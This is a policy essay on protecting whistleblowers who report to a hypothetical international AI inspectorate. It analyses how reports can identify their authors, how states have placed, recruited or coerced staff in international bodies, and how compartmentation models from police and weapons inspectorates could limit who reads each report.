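# Staffing, access and insider threat in the unit that receives whistleblower reports for an international AI inspectorate

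## What the triage unit does and why its staff could expose a reporter

An international AI inspectorate would check whether states comply with an agreement on artificial intelligence, roughly as weapons inspectorates check compliance with arms-control treaties. It might look for hidden data centres, or for training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) larger than the agreement allows. No such body exists, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. The drafts rely in part on employees of AI developers and their suppliers to report violations in confidence.

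The triage unit consists of the inspectorate staff who first receive, read, sort and pass on whistleblower reports. The reporter is the person who sends a report, and the reported state is the one whose government or companies the report accuses. That state may well be a member of the inspectorate, with its own nationals on the staff.

Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 made little progress toward an inspectorate. At the UN General Assembly in September, more than 30 countries backed a declaration urging states to explore whether a new AI institution is needed, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by the following year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly was due to hold an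 informal meeting on AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as preparation for a further dialogue in May 2027.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026). The two presidents promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times). The incident channel would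 link governments and carry no reports from employees. Public statements did not specify who would run it, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### One report, from arrival to inspection

This section assumes that a treaty is in force with the limits that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

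The following example is invented, including its numbers. An engineer at an AI company writes to the inspectorate through an anonymous web form. Her company has declared that 2,000 chips at one site only serve existing models to customers. She writes that the chips have been training a new model for six weeks. She says the run restarted on 14 March after a cooling fault in hall 4, and a manager then told the team to log the job as customer traffic. She quotes his message and attaches a screenshot.

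What arrives is the raw report: the original wording, the attachments and any contact details. An officer of the triage unit first works out whether the claim, if true, describes a violation. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 2,000 chips running for 42 days (about 3.6 million seconds) perform

2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is almost three times the limit. Someone then compares the story with what the inspectorate already holds, such as the company's declarations and records of the site's power use. Someone may have to write back with a question. If the engineer wrote in a language that the officer cannot read, a translator sees the text as well, and so can a system administrator with access to the server. All of these people are readers, meaning people who see this particular raw report, whatever their job title.

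If the claim holds up, the unit prepares a clean copy, rewritten without the details that could identify the reporter. From here the invented case can follow *Article X*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that draft, an "Information Consolidation" division receives reports and sends its analysis to an Executive Council. The Council can ask for more information, drop the matter or propose a challenge inspection, which needs a majority vote. The reported state then has 24 hours to give access. During those hours, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors who go in.

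The vote is risky for the engineer if her company is in the United States or China, which are the first members of the Executive Council in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The reported state would then sit on the body that weighs her evidence, so the triage unit would have to write the clean copy assuming that the reported state will read all of it.

### How a report without a name identifies its author

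The engineer left her name out of the report, but this protects her less than it seems to, because her employer and her government can find out who had access to each fact in it.

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by authors mostly at the research organisation RAND. This example assumes that the project has 400. The table uses assumed numbers to show how the list of suspects shrinks as the reported state learns more of what the reporter wrote.

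| Detail in the raw report | People who knew it | People who knew this and everything above |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared training run is under way at the site | 120 | 120 |
| The company logs it as customer traffic | 40 | 31 |
| It restarted on 14 March after a cooling fault in hall 4 | 25 | 8 |
| The wording of the manager's message | 9 | 3 |

If the author had first-hand knowledge of every detail, she belongs to all the groups, and the number of people who do is at most the size of the smallest group. The state doesn't need the whole report to narrow its search, because the sentence about the cooling fault alone reduces the candidates from 400 people to 25. Identifying one person among 400 takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits of information, and this sentence supplies log₂ (400/25), or 4 bits. Duty rosters and message logs may supply much of the rest.

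The method can miss the real reporter, because someone who heard about the fault through gossip won't be on the list. That may protect the reporter, but it doesn't protect the colleagues who are on it. A government willing to punish three people to be sure of punishing the right one doesn't need to narrow the list further.

How exposed a reporter is depends on the kind of violation. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each kind. For a hidden data centre, the list runs from AI researchers to construction crews, chip suppliers and staff in finance, procurement and law. For secret work in a declared data centre, the list is shorter and includes the people who do the work, the officials who order it, the staff who run the computing cluster and anyone who helps to deceive the monitoring equipment. Some of the fields involved are very small. A hardware security academic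 told them that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in the field, and maybe a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware, whose members know one another. A report on how a company had tampered with its chips would come close to identifying the person who wrote it.

A state that deliberately breaks the treaty will let as few people as possible know each fact, so each fact in a report points to fewer people. Automation may have the same effect by reducing the number of humans who know about a prohibited project at all. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement enters into force.

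The triage unit cannot solve this by deleting the details on arrival, because the date, the hall and the manager's message make the report believable and tell inspectors where to go. Some staff must see them. Even a perfect clean copy reveals a little once inspectors act on it, since going straight to hall 4 shows that somebody told them about it. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives reporters some protection, perhaps unintentionally, because the division that receives insiders' reports also receives intelligence from member states. A reported state therefore cannot be certain that an inspection began with one of its own citizens.

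### What the proposals provide for

The engineer has strong formal rights. *Article X* requires secure, confidential reporting channels with the option of anonymity. The agency and the member states may disclose a reporter's identity only when "strictly necessary" and with protective measures in place. Unauthorised disclosure and mistreatment of a reporter both violate the treaty. Member states must void contract terms that forbid such reports, and must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to reporters and their families.

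These clauses have two gaps that matter for the triage unit. They forbid the disclosure of protected identities, but someone who reads a report and repeats one sentence about a cooling fault could argue that he has disclosed no identity because he named nobody. They also require each state to set up a domestic channel that works with the international one, so a report could pass through an office of the government it accuses. *Article X* has no rule on who may read a report once it arrives.

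Baker and colleagues give much more practical detail, but they concentrate on how an employee can reach the inspectors. They warn that a state could block or alter an insider's messages, and that the usual tools for secure communication do not protect someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose screen a camera is filming. They propose that the company regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspecting side physically controls, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a reporter. In a footnote, they add that all visits should last equally long, because a longer one would suggest that the employee had something to report. They also recommend "strong internal processes for protecting confidentiality" there, but the appendix on whistleblower programmes contains nothing else about what happens among the inspectorate's own staff. Yet the scheme depends on those staff,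 because the company knows who visited on which day. If a staff member who reads the reports lets slip that one came in on a Tuesday, the company can narrow its search to that day's visitors.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) divides the work of a whistleblower office into attracting reports and processing them, and deals "exclusively" with the first. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning, who had leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who had leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. Four people are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails, and lists of notable whistleblowers will miss most of those who stayed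 anonymous. Drawing cases from these lists also makes the retaliation figure less reliable. But most of these people faced an employer or an agency in a country with working courts, and an engineer who reports her own government to a foreign body could expect worse retaliation.

Their only advice on processing reports is that the office should have enough staff and money and take cybersecurity measures to protect identities. Scher places whistleblowers first among his mechanisms for finding covert projects but gives them one short paragraph, on channels, rewards and asylum. He also mentions, as an example, a verification body "staffed by representatives from certain signatory countries", but leaves its design open as a political question.

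The staffing of the triage unit is largely undesigned, and the one hint in this literature is worrying. Representatives of states might well serve on secondment, working in the international body while a national government remains their employer. A state could use such a post, or an ordinary job application, to install a placed insider, who already works for that state when they join. It could also win over, pay or threaten a member of staff later, making that person a recruited insider. States have tried both in existing international bodies.

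Organisations that keep secrets have standard defences against insider threats. Vetting checks a person's identity, history, finances and ties, before and during employment. Under a need-to-know rule, staff get information only if their current task requires it, however senior they are. A compartment is a set of information open only to named people. Two-person handling means nobody may open, copy, alter or close a report alone. Neither *Article X* nor the appendix by Baker and colleagues applies any of these defences to the people who read reports.

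### Three failures to prevent

The obvious failure is that a reader exposes the engineer, either by telling the reported state who she is or by giving it enough of her text to work that out. This takes a minute, no document has to leave the building, and nobody can undo it.

A reader can also bury the report by marking it as a duplicate or as not credible, or by leaving it in a queue until the training run is over. A heavy caseload would make this hard to notice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and only 47 whistleblowers received an award. Beri and Baker cite a figure of 30 to 50 staff for sifting its tips, which comes to roughly 500 to 830 tips per person per year. An anonymous reporter is also badly placed to complain if a report is buried. In at least 12 of the 30 cases, the whistleblower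 had doubted that anyone would act on the report, and if the office visibly does nothing, other engineers have a reason to keep quiet.

The third failure is alteration, which needs only a small change. If a reader changes 2,000 chips to 200, the engineer's training run appears to have used only about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, and a prohibited run looks like one that only needed approval. If he changes hall 4 to hall 2, inspectors may spend their visit in the wrong room. The reported state can then point to an inspection that found nothing, and the engineer looks like a liar. A reader can also harm an innocent state by adding an accusation that no reporter made.

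Measures that protect reporters from exposure can also make it easier to bury or alter their reports. If only one officer reads the engineer's report, only one person can betray her, but that officer can also close the file or rewrite it without anyone else knowing what it contained. A second reader would notice, but would also know about the cooling fault in hall 4 and could betray her too.

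## How states get information from inside international bodies

A state that wants to know who reported the cooling fault in its hall 4 can try four routes into the inspectorate. It can place its own people on the staff, recruit existing staff, or threaten them. Fourth, the inspectorate's ordinary procedures may send the information to the state's officials without any staff member being disloyal. There are documented cases of each, although some rest on court verdicts and others on the word of an intelligence service or anonymous officials.

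### Placing staff

In April 2022 the Netherlands refused entry to a man who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. He presented himself as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

Cherkasov lived under a false Brazilian identity for twelve years, according to Petrov (2026) in *Brazil Clears an Alleged Russian Spy's Path Home. The US Objects*. Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) reports that he studied politics at Trinity College Dublin from 2014 to 2018 and then took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. He kept a blog that called Vladimir Putin a "cancer". One of his Johns Hopkins professors wrote him a recommendation letter for the ICC.

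After this preparation, he applied for an internship at the ICC, which was then investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and Georgia. Although the post was junior, the AIVD says it would have given him access to the court's building and systems, and he could have looked for sources among the staff.

Checking his CV would probably not have exposed him, because the degrees and the recommendation were genuine. A rule keeping Russians away from files about Russia would not have helped either, since he was posing as a Brazilian. A counterintelligence service in the host country stopped him, and its statement does not explain how it identified him. An inspectorate would also depend on its host for counterintelligence, and the host might have its own interest in the reports. But the inspectorate can control what newcomers have access to. If only people on a named list can open raw reports,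 an intern would still have to recruit one of them.

Cherkasov's punishment was too modest to deter a state that spends a decade preparing one officer. The Dutch sent him to Brazil, which imprisoned him for identity fraud. Justice Info's *Brazil authorizes expulsion of Russian accused of espionage* gives the sentence as 15 years, while RFE/RL's *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent in US* gives it as five. The United States charged him in 2023 with acting as a Russian agent from 2012 to 2022, according to DW's *US charges alleged Russian spy who tried to infiltrate ICC* (2023). In July 2026, after he had spent about four years in prison, Brazil ordered his expulsion without saying where to, and Brazilian media expected him to go to Russia.

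The Soviet Union openly placed many of its people at the United Nations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which US intelligence agencies prepared, counts 773 Soviet staff across the UN system in 1984, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The report says that about a quarter of the Soviet staff were intelligence officers and that all the others had to answer requests from the KGB, the Soviet security service.

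The Senate report is one side's account of the other during the Cold War, and it gives little evidence for its figure of a quarter. Arkady Shevchenko, the senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected in 1978, gave a similar account. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N.* (1985) reports that he wrote that every Soviet citizen who took the staff oath, which forbids taking instructions from any government, had to commit perjury. But the Senate report also draws on at least one defector, so the two accounts may not be independent.

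According to the report, Moscow nominated and seconded Soviet citizens to the UN rather than letting them apply themselves. A UN information office in Moscow, which the KGB controlled, did the paperwork, and the forms for KGB officers contained invented careers. If Moscow badly wanted a post, it put forward one outstanding candidate. It also deliberately stayed below its share of posts, which strengthened its claim to the ones it wanted. Gely Dneprovsky, the Soviet head of personnel in Geneva, hired people on temporary contracts that needed no approval from New York. They could then apply for permanent posts as internal candidates.

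Some of the most useful posts were in support services, as the table shows. Its last column gives the nearest equivalent in an AI inspectorate.

| Post at the UN | What it offered, according to the Senate committee | Equivalent for the triage unit |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel office | Files on staff and applicants, with hints of character weaknesses and money trouble | Staff who know which colleagues read reports and which of them are in debt |
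| Conference and translation services | Advance copies of speeches, and Soviet supervisors who could free officers for intelligence work | Translators who read whole raw reports |
| Secretary-General's office | All personnel records, and access to any office in the Secretary-General's name | Assistants who can ask for a file on behalf of the head of the inspectorate |

An inspectorate that vetted only its analysts would miss all of these people.

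The American response did little about access inside the UN. The Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985) reports that Senator William Roth proposed putting the same travel limits on Soviet UN staff as on Soviet diplomats, and that the UN was likely to regard this as a breach of a 1947 agreement. Congress later passed such limits, and the State Department ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. These measures made it harder for intelligence officers to travel and meet agents in the United States, but Secretariat staff kept their access to personnel files and translations.

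The European Union seems to have had a similar problem with a secondment in the 2010s. Panyi (2025), in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network*, describes a Hungarian diplomat in Brussels, "E.", who asked Hungarian officials in 2013 and 2014 which of their compatriots worked where. Hungary's foreign intelligence agency, the Information Office, then seconded E. to a counterintelligence unit in one of the EU's security departments. Two officials who knew E. wrote to warn the European Commission's security department. A member of that department called one of them back and said that the matter was not serious and that E.'s secondment would end in a few days anyway. The other official believed E. had been able to see the entire staff database.

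Panyi's sources for this are anonymous. If they are right, E. was working in the office responsible for detecting people like E. A ban on secondment to the triage unit would have kept out E. and the Soviet nominees, but not Cherkasov, who applied as an individual.

### Recruiting staff already in post

Recruitment starts with finding out who has access and what that person wants. An officer then makes friendly contact, asks for something and offers something in return. The clearest court case involves a company, and it closely resembles the triage unit's problem because the state was looking for its own critics.

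From 2013 to 2015, Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa at Twitter. The job gave him access to a tool that displayed users' private, identifying data (Collins 2026). Prosecutors said he used it to look up Saudi dissidents. He passed what he found to a high-level Saudi official and received $300,000, according to The Center Square. When FBI agents visited him, he gave them a false invoice to make the money look like a consulting fee.

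A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received a sentence of more than three years. An appeal court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his obstruction conviction (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling did not depend on whether he had passed on the data. Prosecutors should not have tried the obstruction charge in California because he had handed over the false invoice at his home in Seattle (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026).

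For a state with a large AI project to hide, $300,000 is very little. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the 2,000 chips in the engineer's report cost $60 million, or 200 times as much. An inspectorate cannot pay its staff so well that no government could outbid it.

A need-to-know rule could make the access harder to sell. A manager of media partnerships had little obvious need for dissidents' private data, but he had access to the tool. Under the rule, he would have needed a current task involving each account he looked up, and someone else would have had to check that the task was real. In the triage unit, the rule would stop officers from opening the engineer's report unless it was assigned to them, but it would not stop the officer handling her case from selling it.

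The approaches in Brussels are less certain, but Panyi's account describes each step. The Information Office used state databases to profile every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful. Officers posing as diplomats at Hungary's mission to the EU then contacted some of them. One officer, "V.", met a Commission official two to four times a year, usually in a park. Eventually V. asked the official to sign a paper that would have made him a secret collaborator. V. knew the official did not care about money for himself, so he offered funding for an organisation the official supported.

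Another Commission official accepted an invitation to consult with several people at the foreign ministry in Budapest. Shortly before the meeting, a caller moved it to a café in a shopping mall, where only one person turned up. That person asked for internal Commission documents and appealed to the official's patriotism. The official refused and left.

The people who described these approaches to Panyi had turned them down. Panyi does not know how many others accepted, and those who did would have had good reason not to talk to a journalist. One episode suggests that the Hungarian government did get relevant information from inside the Commission. A media company in dispute with the government had sought the Commission's help, and details of a closed-door meeting in Brussels reached the government. The company suspected a Hungarian member of the Commission's team but apparently had no proof.

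After these reports appeared in October 2025, the European Commission set up an internal group to investigate. In findings dated April 2026, the group confirmed that Hungary sent intelligence officers to its mission between 2013 and 2016 and that they approached Hungarian officials for detailed information, according to Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026). The group could not establish that anyone except the officers was responsible. Olivér Várhelyi, who headed the mission from 2015 to 2019 and is now a European commissioner, says he knew nothing about it.

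Even the dates remain unclear. The Commission believes the activity stopped in 2016, but Panyi's sources describe meetings with V. up to 2017, and the summary of Euronews' *Commissioner Várhelyi faces criticism after spy ring confirmation* (2026) gives the period as 2012 to 2018. Agence Europe's *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in May that "no serious security breach could be identified". This is weak reassurance, because the Commission also said it had only limited tools for investigating, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026).

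The network collapsed partly because V. was careless and partly because some EU employees reported him. The triage unit could require its staff to report every approach by a government official, including friendly ones. But nobody seems to have acted on the two officials' warnings about E. The rule only works if someone is responsible for following up and staff don't lose interesting work for reporting. Keeping staff lists confidential would also help, because an officer who can't tell which of his compatriots read whistleblower reports has to approach more people, which makes it more likely that someone will report him.

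### Coercion through pay, career or family

Someone who has turned down a bribe may still give in to a threat. To use a threat, a state needs to know what the staff member depends on at home and be able to take it away. It does not have to carry out the threat, or even state it clearly, if the person already knows what they could lose by refusing.

The Soviet system made this dependence almost complete. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, each Soviet employee handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the Soviet mission, who paid back what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent. When employees left the UN, their pension contributions went to the mission too. The mission collected about $20 million a year this way, or roughly $25,000 for each of some 800 employees.

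The Soviet Union controlled its staff's careers just as tightly. They served on short contracts and then returned to related jobs at Soviet ministries. The Soviet mission evaluated their work, and a KGB officer there watched their conduct. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, including social ones. Whatever a translator thought of the Soviet cause, refusing to describe a document to the KGB would have meant defying the people who set their pay and decided on their next job.

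The report says that Soviet officials also put pressure on UN employees of other nationalities, blocking promotions and making working conditions unpleasant for those who would not cooperate. They could also search personnel files for weak points, and the UN's legal office held information about employees' debts and marriages. The threat to a triage officer from a third country might therefore come from a supervisor in the same building.

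Some cases from Brussels are milder. According to Panyi, Hungarian staff who dealt with economic and financial issues complained that intelligence officers pressed them to change what the Commission wrote. One source remembered being told, "Rewrite this, take that out." Another official, who had worked on a document critical of the Hungarian government, said that Várhelyi had complained to their superior that they were hostile to the government. Nobody has shown how Várhelyi knew who was involved, or that he used intelligence reports to find out. In the triage unit, the same pressure could lead staff to alter a detail in a report, such as changing "hall 4" to "hall 2".

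Neither the Senate report nor Panyi describes a state threatening an employee's relatives or refusing a passport, but both are easy to imagine. A triage officer may have parents in the reported state, or may have to visit its consulate to renew a passport. Vetting can find these ties but cannot remove them, and an officer who has them may be honest when hired. A government that controls exit from the country and most of the good jobs can make much stronger threats than one whose citizens can leave and find work elsewhere.

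The inspectorate can reduce some of this dependence. It can pay salaries and pensions directly to staff, forbid them to pass any of the money to a government, and refuse to let governments decide whether a contract continues. The host country could offer residence to staff and their close relatives after their service ends. A reader who refuses to betray a reporter may also need the asylum that *Article X* offers to reporters. A staff member under threat should be able to hand over a case at once without proving the threat. None of this protects a brother or a parent who stays behind, so the inspectorate has to assume that even a loyal reader could one day have to choose between protecting a reporter and protecting their own family.

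### Disclosure by routine

An organisation can also expose people by following its own procedures. Staff send forms, drafts and requests to governments every day. The usual list of recipients may include a government that should not see a particular item, so a staff member can send it there without breaking any rule.

Vetting can itself help a state find people to recruit. Before an EU employee can see classified documents, their papers go to the intelligence service of their country of citizenship for screening, a Commission official told Panyi. A hostile member state then learns which of its citizens work on the most sensitive matters. The official said the EU "practically paints a target on its own people". Each screening request would have helped the Information Office work out which Hungarians were worth approaching.

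Suppose an inspectorate employs 60 nationals of one state, six of whom read whistleblower reports in the triage unit. If it asks that state to screen only those six, it gives the state a list of the readers. If it asks for the same screening of all 60, the state can't tell from the list which six are readers, and an officer who picks a name at random has a one in ten chance of finding one. This requires ten times as many screenings. The inspectorate could have another service do the screening instead of the home state, but that service would know much less about each person's life at home.

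The UN's conference services had a related weakness. Speakers supplied texts in advance so that interpreters could prepare, and the Senate report says that the office, which Soviet staff dominated, gave Soviet diplomats advance copies. The procedure was sensible, but it gave staff access to speeches before delivery, and they could easily pass on copies.

The engineer's report could leave the triage unit in similar ways. An officer might send her screenshot to an outside translation firm in her own country. A clerk might copy a summary to the domestic reporting office that *Article X* requires each state to set up, because the two channels are supposed to work together under the procedure. An inspector might ask her government a technical question that only makes sense if someone has mentioned the cooling fault. Staff who check the rules before sending any of these messages will find that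 they are allowed to send it.

A ban on disclosing identities would not cover these messages. A better rule would keep everything in a report inside the unit by default, and a named officer would approve each exception after checking whether the recipient belongs to the reported state. That officer would need to know which state is accused, but not the engineer's name or her original text. Every message would take time to check, including the large majority that are harmless. The rule would also have to cover messages that do not look like disclosures, such as a request for a visa or a security screening.

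### What the known cases leave out

In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents. They included questions that inspectors planned to ask in upcoming inspections, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and remove evidence that contradicts them. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the incident dated back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025).

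Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA's report does not discuss how Iran got the documents. A staff member could have passed them on, hackers could have copied them, or they could have leaked from a government that had received them, so the case does not prove that there was an insider. It does show that an inspectorate with decades of experience can lose the kind of material it most needs to protect. If the same happened to an AI inspectorate, it might know that the engineer's report had reached her government but not which of its own defences had failed.

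The other cases became public because something went wrong for the state behind them. A foreign service identified Cherkasov, investigators learned of Abouammo's payment, V. was careless, and people defected from the Soviet Union. A triage officer who reads the engineer's report and mentions the cooling fault once, over dinner on a visit home, leaves no comparable trace. Panyi's sources say that recruited Hungarians usually met their handlers in Hungary, where colleagues in Brussels would not see them.

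The cases therefore do not show how common insiders are, or which of the four routes states use most. Three exposed insiders would suggest a total of about six if half of all insiders were exposed, but about 60 if only one in 20 were, and nobody knows the true share. The cases probably also make states look clumsier than they are, so a control that would have caught V. may fail against a more patient officer. Most of the cases concern policy papers, influence or technology. The Twitter case is the only one in which a court established that a state had paid an employee for the personal data of its critics.

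A long period without a known leak is also weak evidence that no one is leaking. If an insider in the triage unit has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year (again an assumed figure), the chance that they read reports for five years without being noticed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

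## Dividing the work so that few people see the raw report

Since an insider may go unnoticed for years, the inspectorate has to plan as if one of its readers already works for the reported state. It can limit the damage by letting very few people read each raw report and giving everyone else only the part they need.

### How the risk grows with each reader

Suppose each reader of the engineer's report has a probability p of being compromised, meaning that they pass information to the reported state. Suppose also that one reader's loyalty has nothing to do with another's. One reader is loyal with probability 1 − p, so all n readers are loyal with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

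1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an assumed p of 0.02, this is about 6 percent for 3 readers, 22 percent for 12 and 55 percent for 40. An office can reach 40 readers without anyone planning it, because supervisors, translators, system administrators and everyone copied in on an email may all see the report.

Nobody knows p, since the known cases give no rate and p must depend on how badly a particular state wants the information. If p is 0.002, 40 readers carry a risk of about 8 percent, but if it is 0.1, three readers carry a risk of 27 percent. An inspectorate therefore can't use the formula to determine whether its unit is safe, but removing a reader lowers the risk at any value of p.

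The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If one hostile personnel officer hired all 12 readers, they might be all loyal or all compromised. The risk of having at least one compromised reader would then be 2 percent instead of 22, but in that 2 percent of cases every reader would be working for the state. At the other extreme, a state might stop after recruiting one reader, because a second would cost money and add little. The risks would then add up to 12 × 0.02, or 24 percent. For 40 readers, the two extremes are 2 percent and 80 percent.

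It also matters whether the same people read every report. Suppose a unit has 12 officers and receives 100 reports. If the same three officers read all 100, there is a 6 percent chance that the state can learn about every reporter. If four groups of three read 25 reports each, the chance that at least one group is compromised rises to 22 percent, but one compromised group exposes only a quarter of the reports. On average the state sees about six reports either way. An inspectorate would probably prefer the groups, since losing every reporter at once could end the programme, but it would have to accept a higher chance of losing some of them.

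### The sterile corridor

Detectives want everything an informant knows, but each detective who learns where a tip came from might accidentally reveal the source to the suspects. Some police forces therefore separate the officers who deal with informants from those who investigate the crimes, an arrangement police call a sterile corridor.

Under the British Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice*, every informant has a handler, who deals with them from day to day, records what they say and looks after their safety. A controller supervises the handler, and a separate authorising officer decides whether the police may use the informant. The code, which also covers the intelligence services, allows information to be passed on only to people who need to know it, and only in as much detail as they need, so they get only a summary if that is enough.

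Jonathan Murphy, who later became chief constable of Merseyside Police, set up the country's first dedicated informant unit, according to his *Statement of Sir Jonathan Michael Murphy, QPM, DL* (2020). He gave the statement to an Australian inquiry into Victoria Police, which had adopted the sterile corridor from 2003. A 2004 Victoria Police project report describes how information was to be "sanitised" before it went to investigators, according to the Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants in *Victoria Police's implementation of the Kellam Report recommendations*.

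Victoria also had the kind of leak that the corridor should prevent. In 2005, a watchdog found that copies of a police report containing statements by Terrence Hodson, then an informant, had probably circulated among criminals. The watchdog described the force's rules on document security as part of a "confusing array" of instructions on informants.

In the triage unit, the handler's equivalent would be a case officer who reads the raw report and writes back to the reporter. Technical assessors would take the place of the detectives, judging the claim without any means of contacting the reporter. An assessor who could write to the engineer could ask which shift she worked, and the question would look like part of the job. The separation also protects the inspectorate if the reported state sends in a false report to learn from the replies what the inspectorate already knows, because the case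 officer would not have seen the inspectorate's files on the site and so could not reveal what they contain.

The police comparison is weaker in other ways. A police handler can give an informant tasks and build a relationship over months, but the inspectorate's case officer may exchange three messages with someone whose name he never learns. A state that is the subject of a report may also have a vote on who runs the inspectorate, which criminal suspects don't normally have in choosing a chief of police.

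### How weapons inspectorates restrict their own secrets

In 2000 Hans Blix was preparing UNMOVIC, a new UN body for weapons inspections in Iraq. Its predecessor, UNSCOM, had faced allegations of espionage, and Blix had the impression that different groups there had handled intelligence that came in through many channels. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000), he described his plan as a "one-way street" in which governments would supply intelligence and get none in return. One official would receive all of it and judge its quality, sometimes with help from a specialist in biology or chemistry. Blix reserved the right to see it himself. Anyone else would need permission from the government that supplied it, which would also decide whether inspectors could use it on site without endangering its source.

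That makes two readers, or three with a specialist. Blix said the same arrangement had worked when he ran the IAEA, but he gave no details, and UNMOVIC had not yet received any intelligence data when he spoke. The interview is therefore better evidence of what Blix wanted than of how well limiting access works.

The triage unit would start from a worse position than UNMOVIC. Blix remarked that defectors go to governments rather than to an inspectorate, so a government would have had the chance to remove identifying details before UNMOVIC saw anything. The engineer writes to the inspectorate directly. The unit could still give her the supplier's right to decide. She probably knows better than any officer how many of her colleagues heard about the cooling fault, so the web form could ask her which details few people know and whether inspectors may use them. She could misjudge this, so the case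 officer should be able to withhold a detail that she has cleared.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning them, has much more elaborate rules. Its policy (OPCW 2017) has three levels of classification: restricted, protected and highly protected. The level determines how carefully staff must handle a document, but does not by itself determine who may read it. Access depends on need to know, judged mainly by each person's job description. For highly protected information, someone must authorise access in writing, case by case, and staff must record every access to a physical copy. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* adds that staff should, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility it concerns. An inspection report may need to be rewritten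 in a "less sensitive" form before it is shared beyond the secretariat and the inspected state.

Most of this would suit the triage unit. The criteria for the highest level include serious damage to a national of a member state, which could cover the engineer. But the OPCW wrote its rules mainly to protect states that hand over their own secrets, and some of those rules would endanger someone who informs on a state. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities on its territory. If the triage unit copied that rule, the engineer's government would learn who was about to read her report. Her company's 2,000 chips would also perform another 2 × 10²⁴ operations during the 30 days, twice the treaty's limit for a whole training run. Sending the notices when staff join would avoid the delay, but the state would still have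 a list of readers.

OPCW staff are bound by individual secrecy agreements until five years after they leave. Their duty under the annex not to disclose confidential information has no time limit, but an AI inspectorate should make the agreements permanent too. The British code warns that the danger to an informant may not decline with time, and a government can still punish the engineer after a five-year agreement has expired.

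The IAEA (2026) has shorter rules on confidential information learned through safeguards, its system of nuclear checks. Staff may disclose this information only to the director general and to colleagues whom the director general authorises because their safeguards duties require it. The rules don't limit how many colleagues the director general may authorise. The agency may have taken further precautions, but Iran still obtained confidential IAEA documents.

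### Who sees what at each stage

The table shows one way to combine these models. The release officer in the last row decides whether a clean copy may leave the unit.

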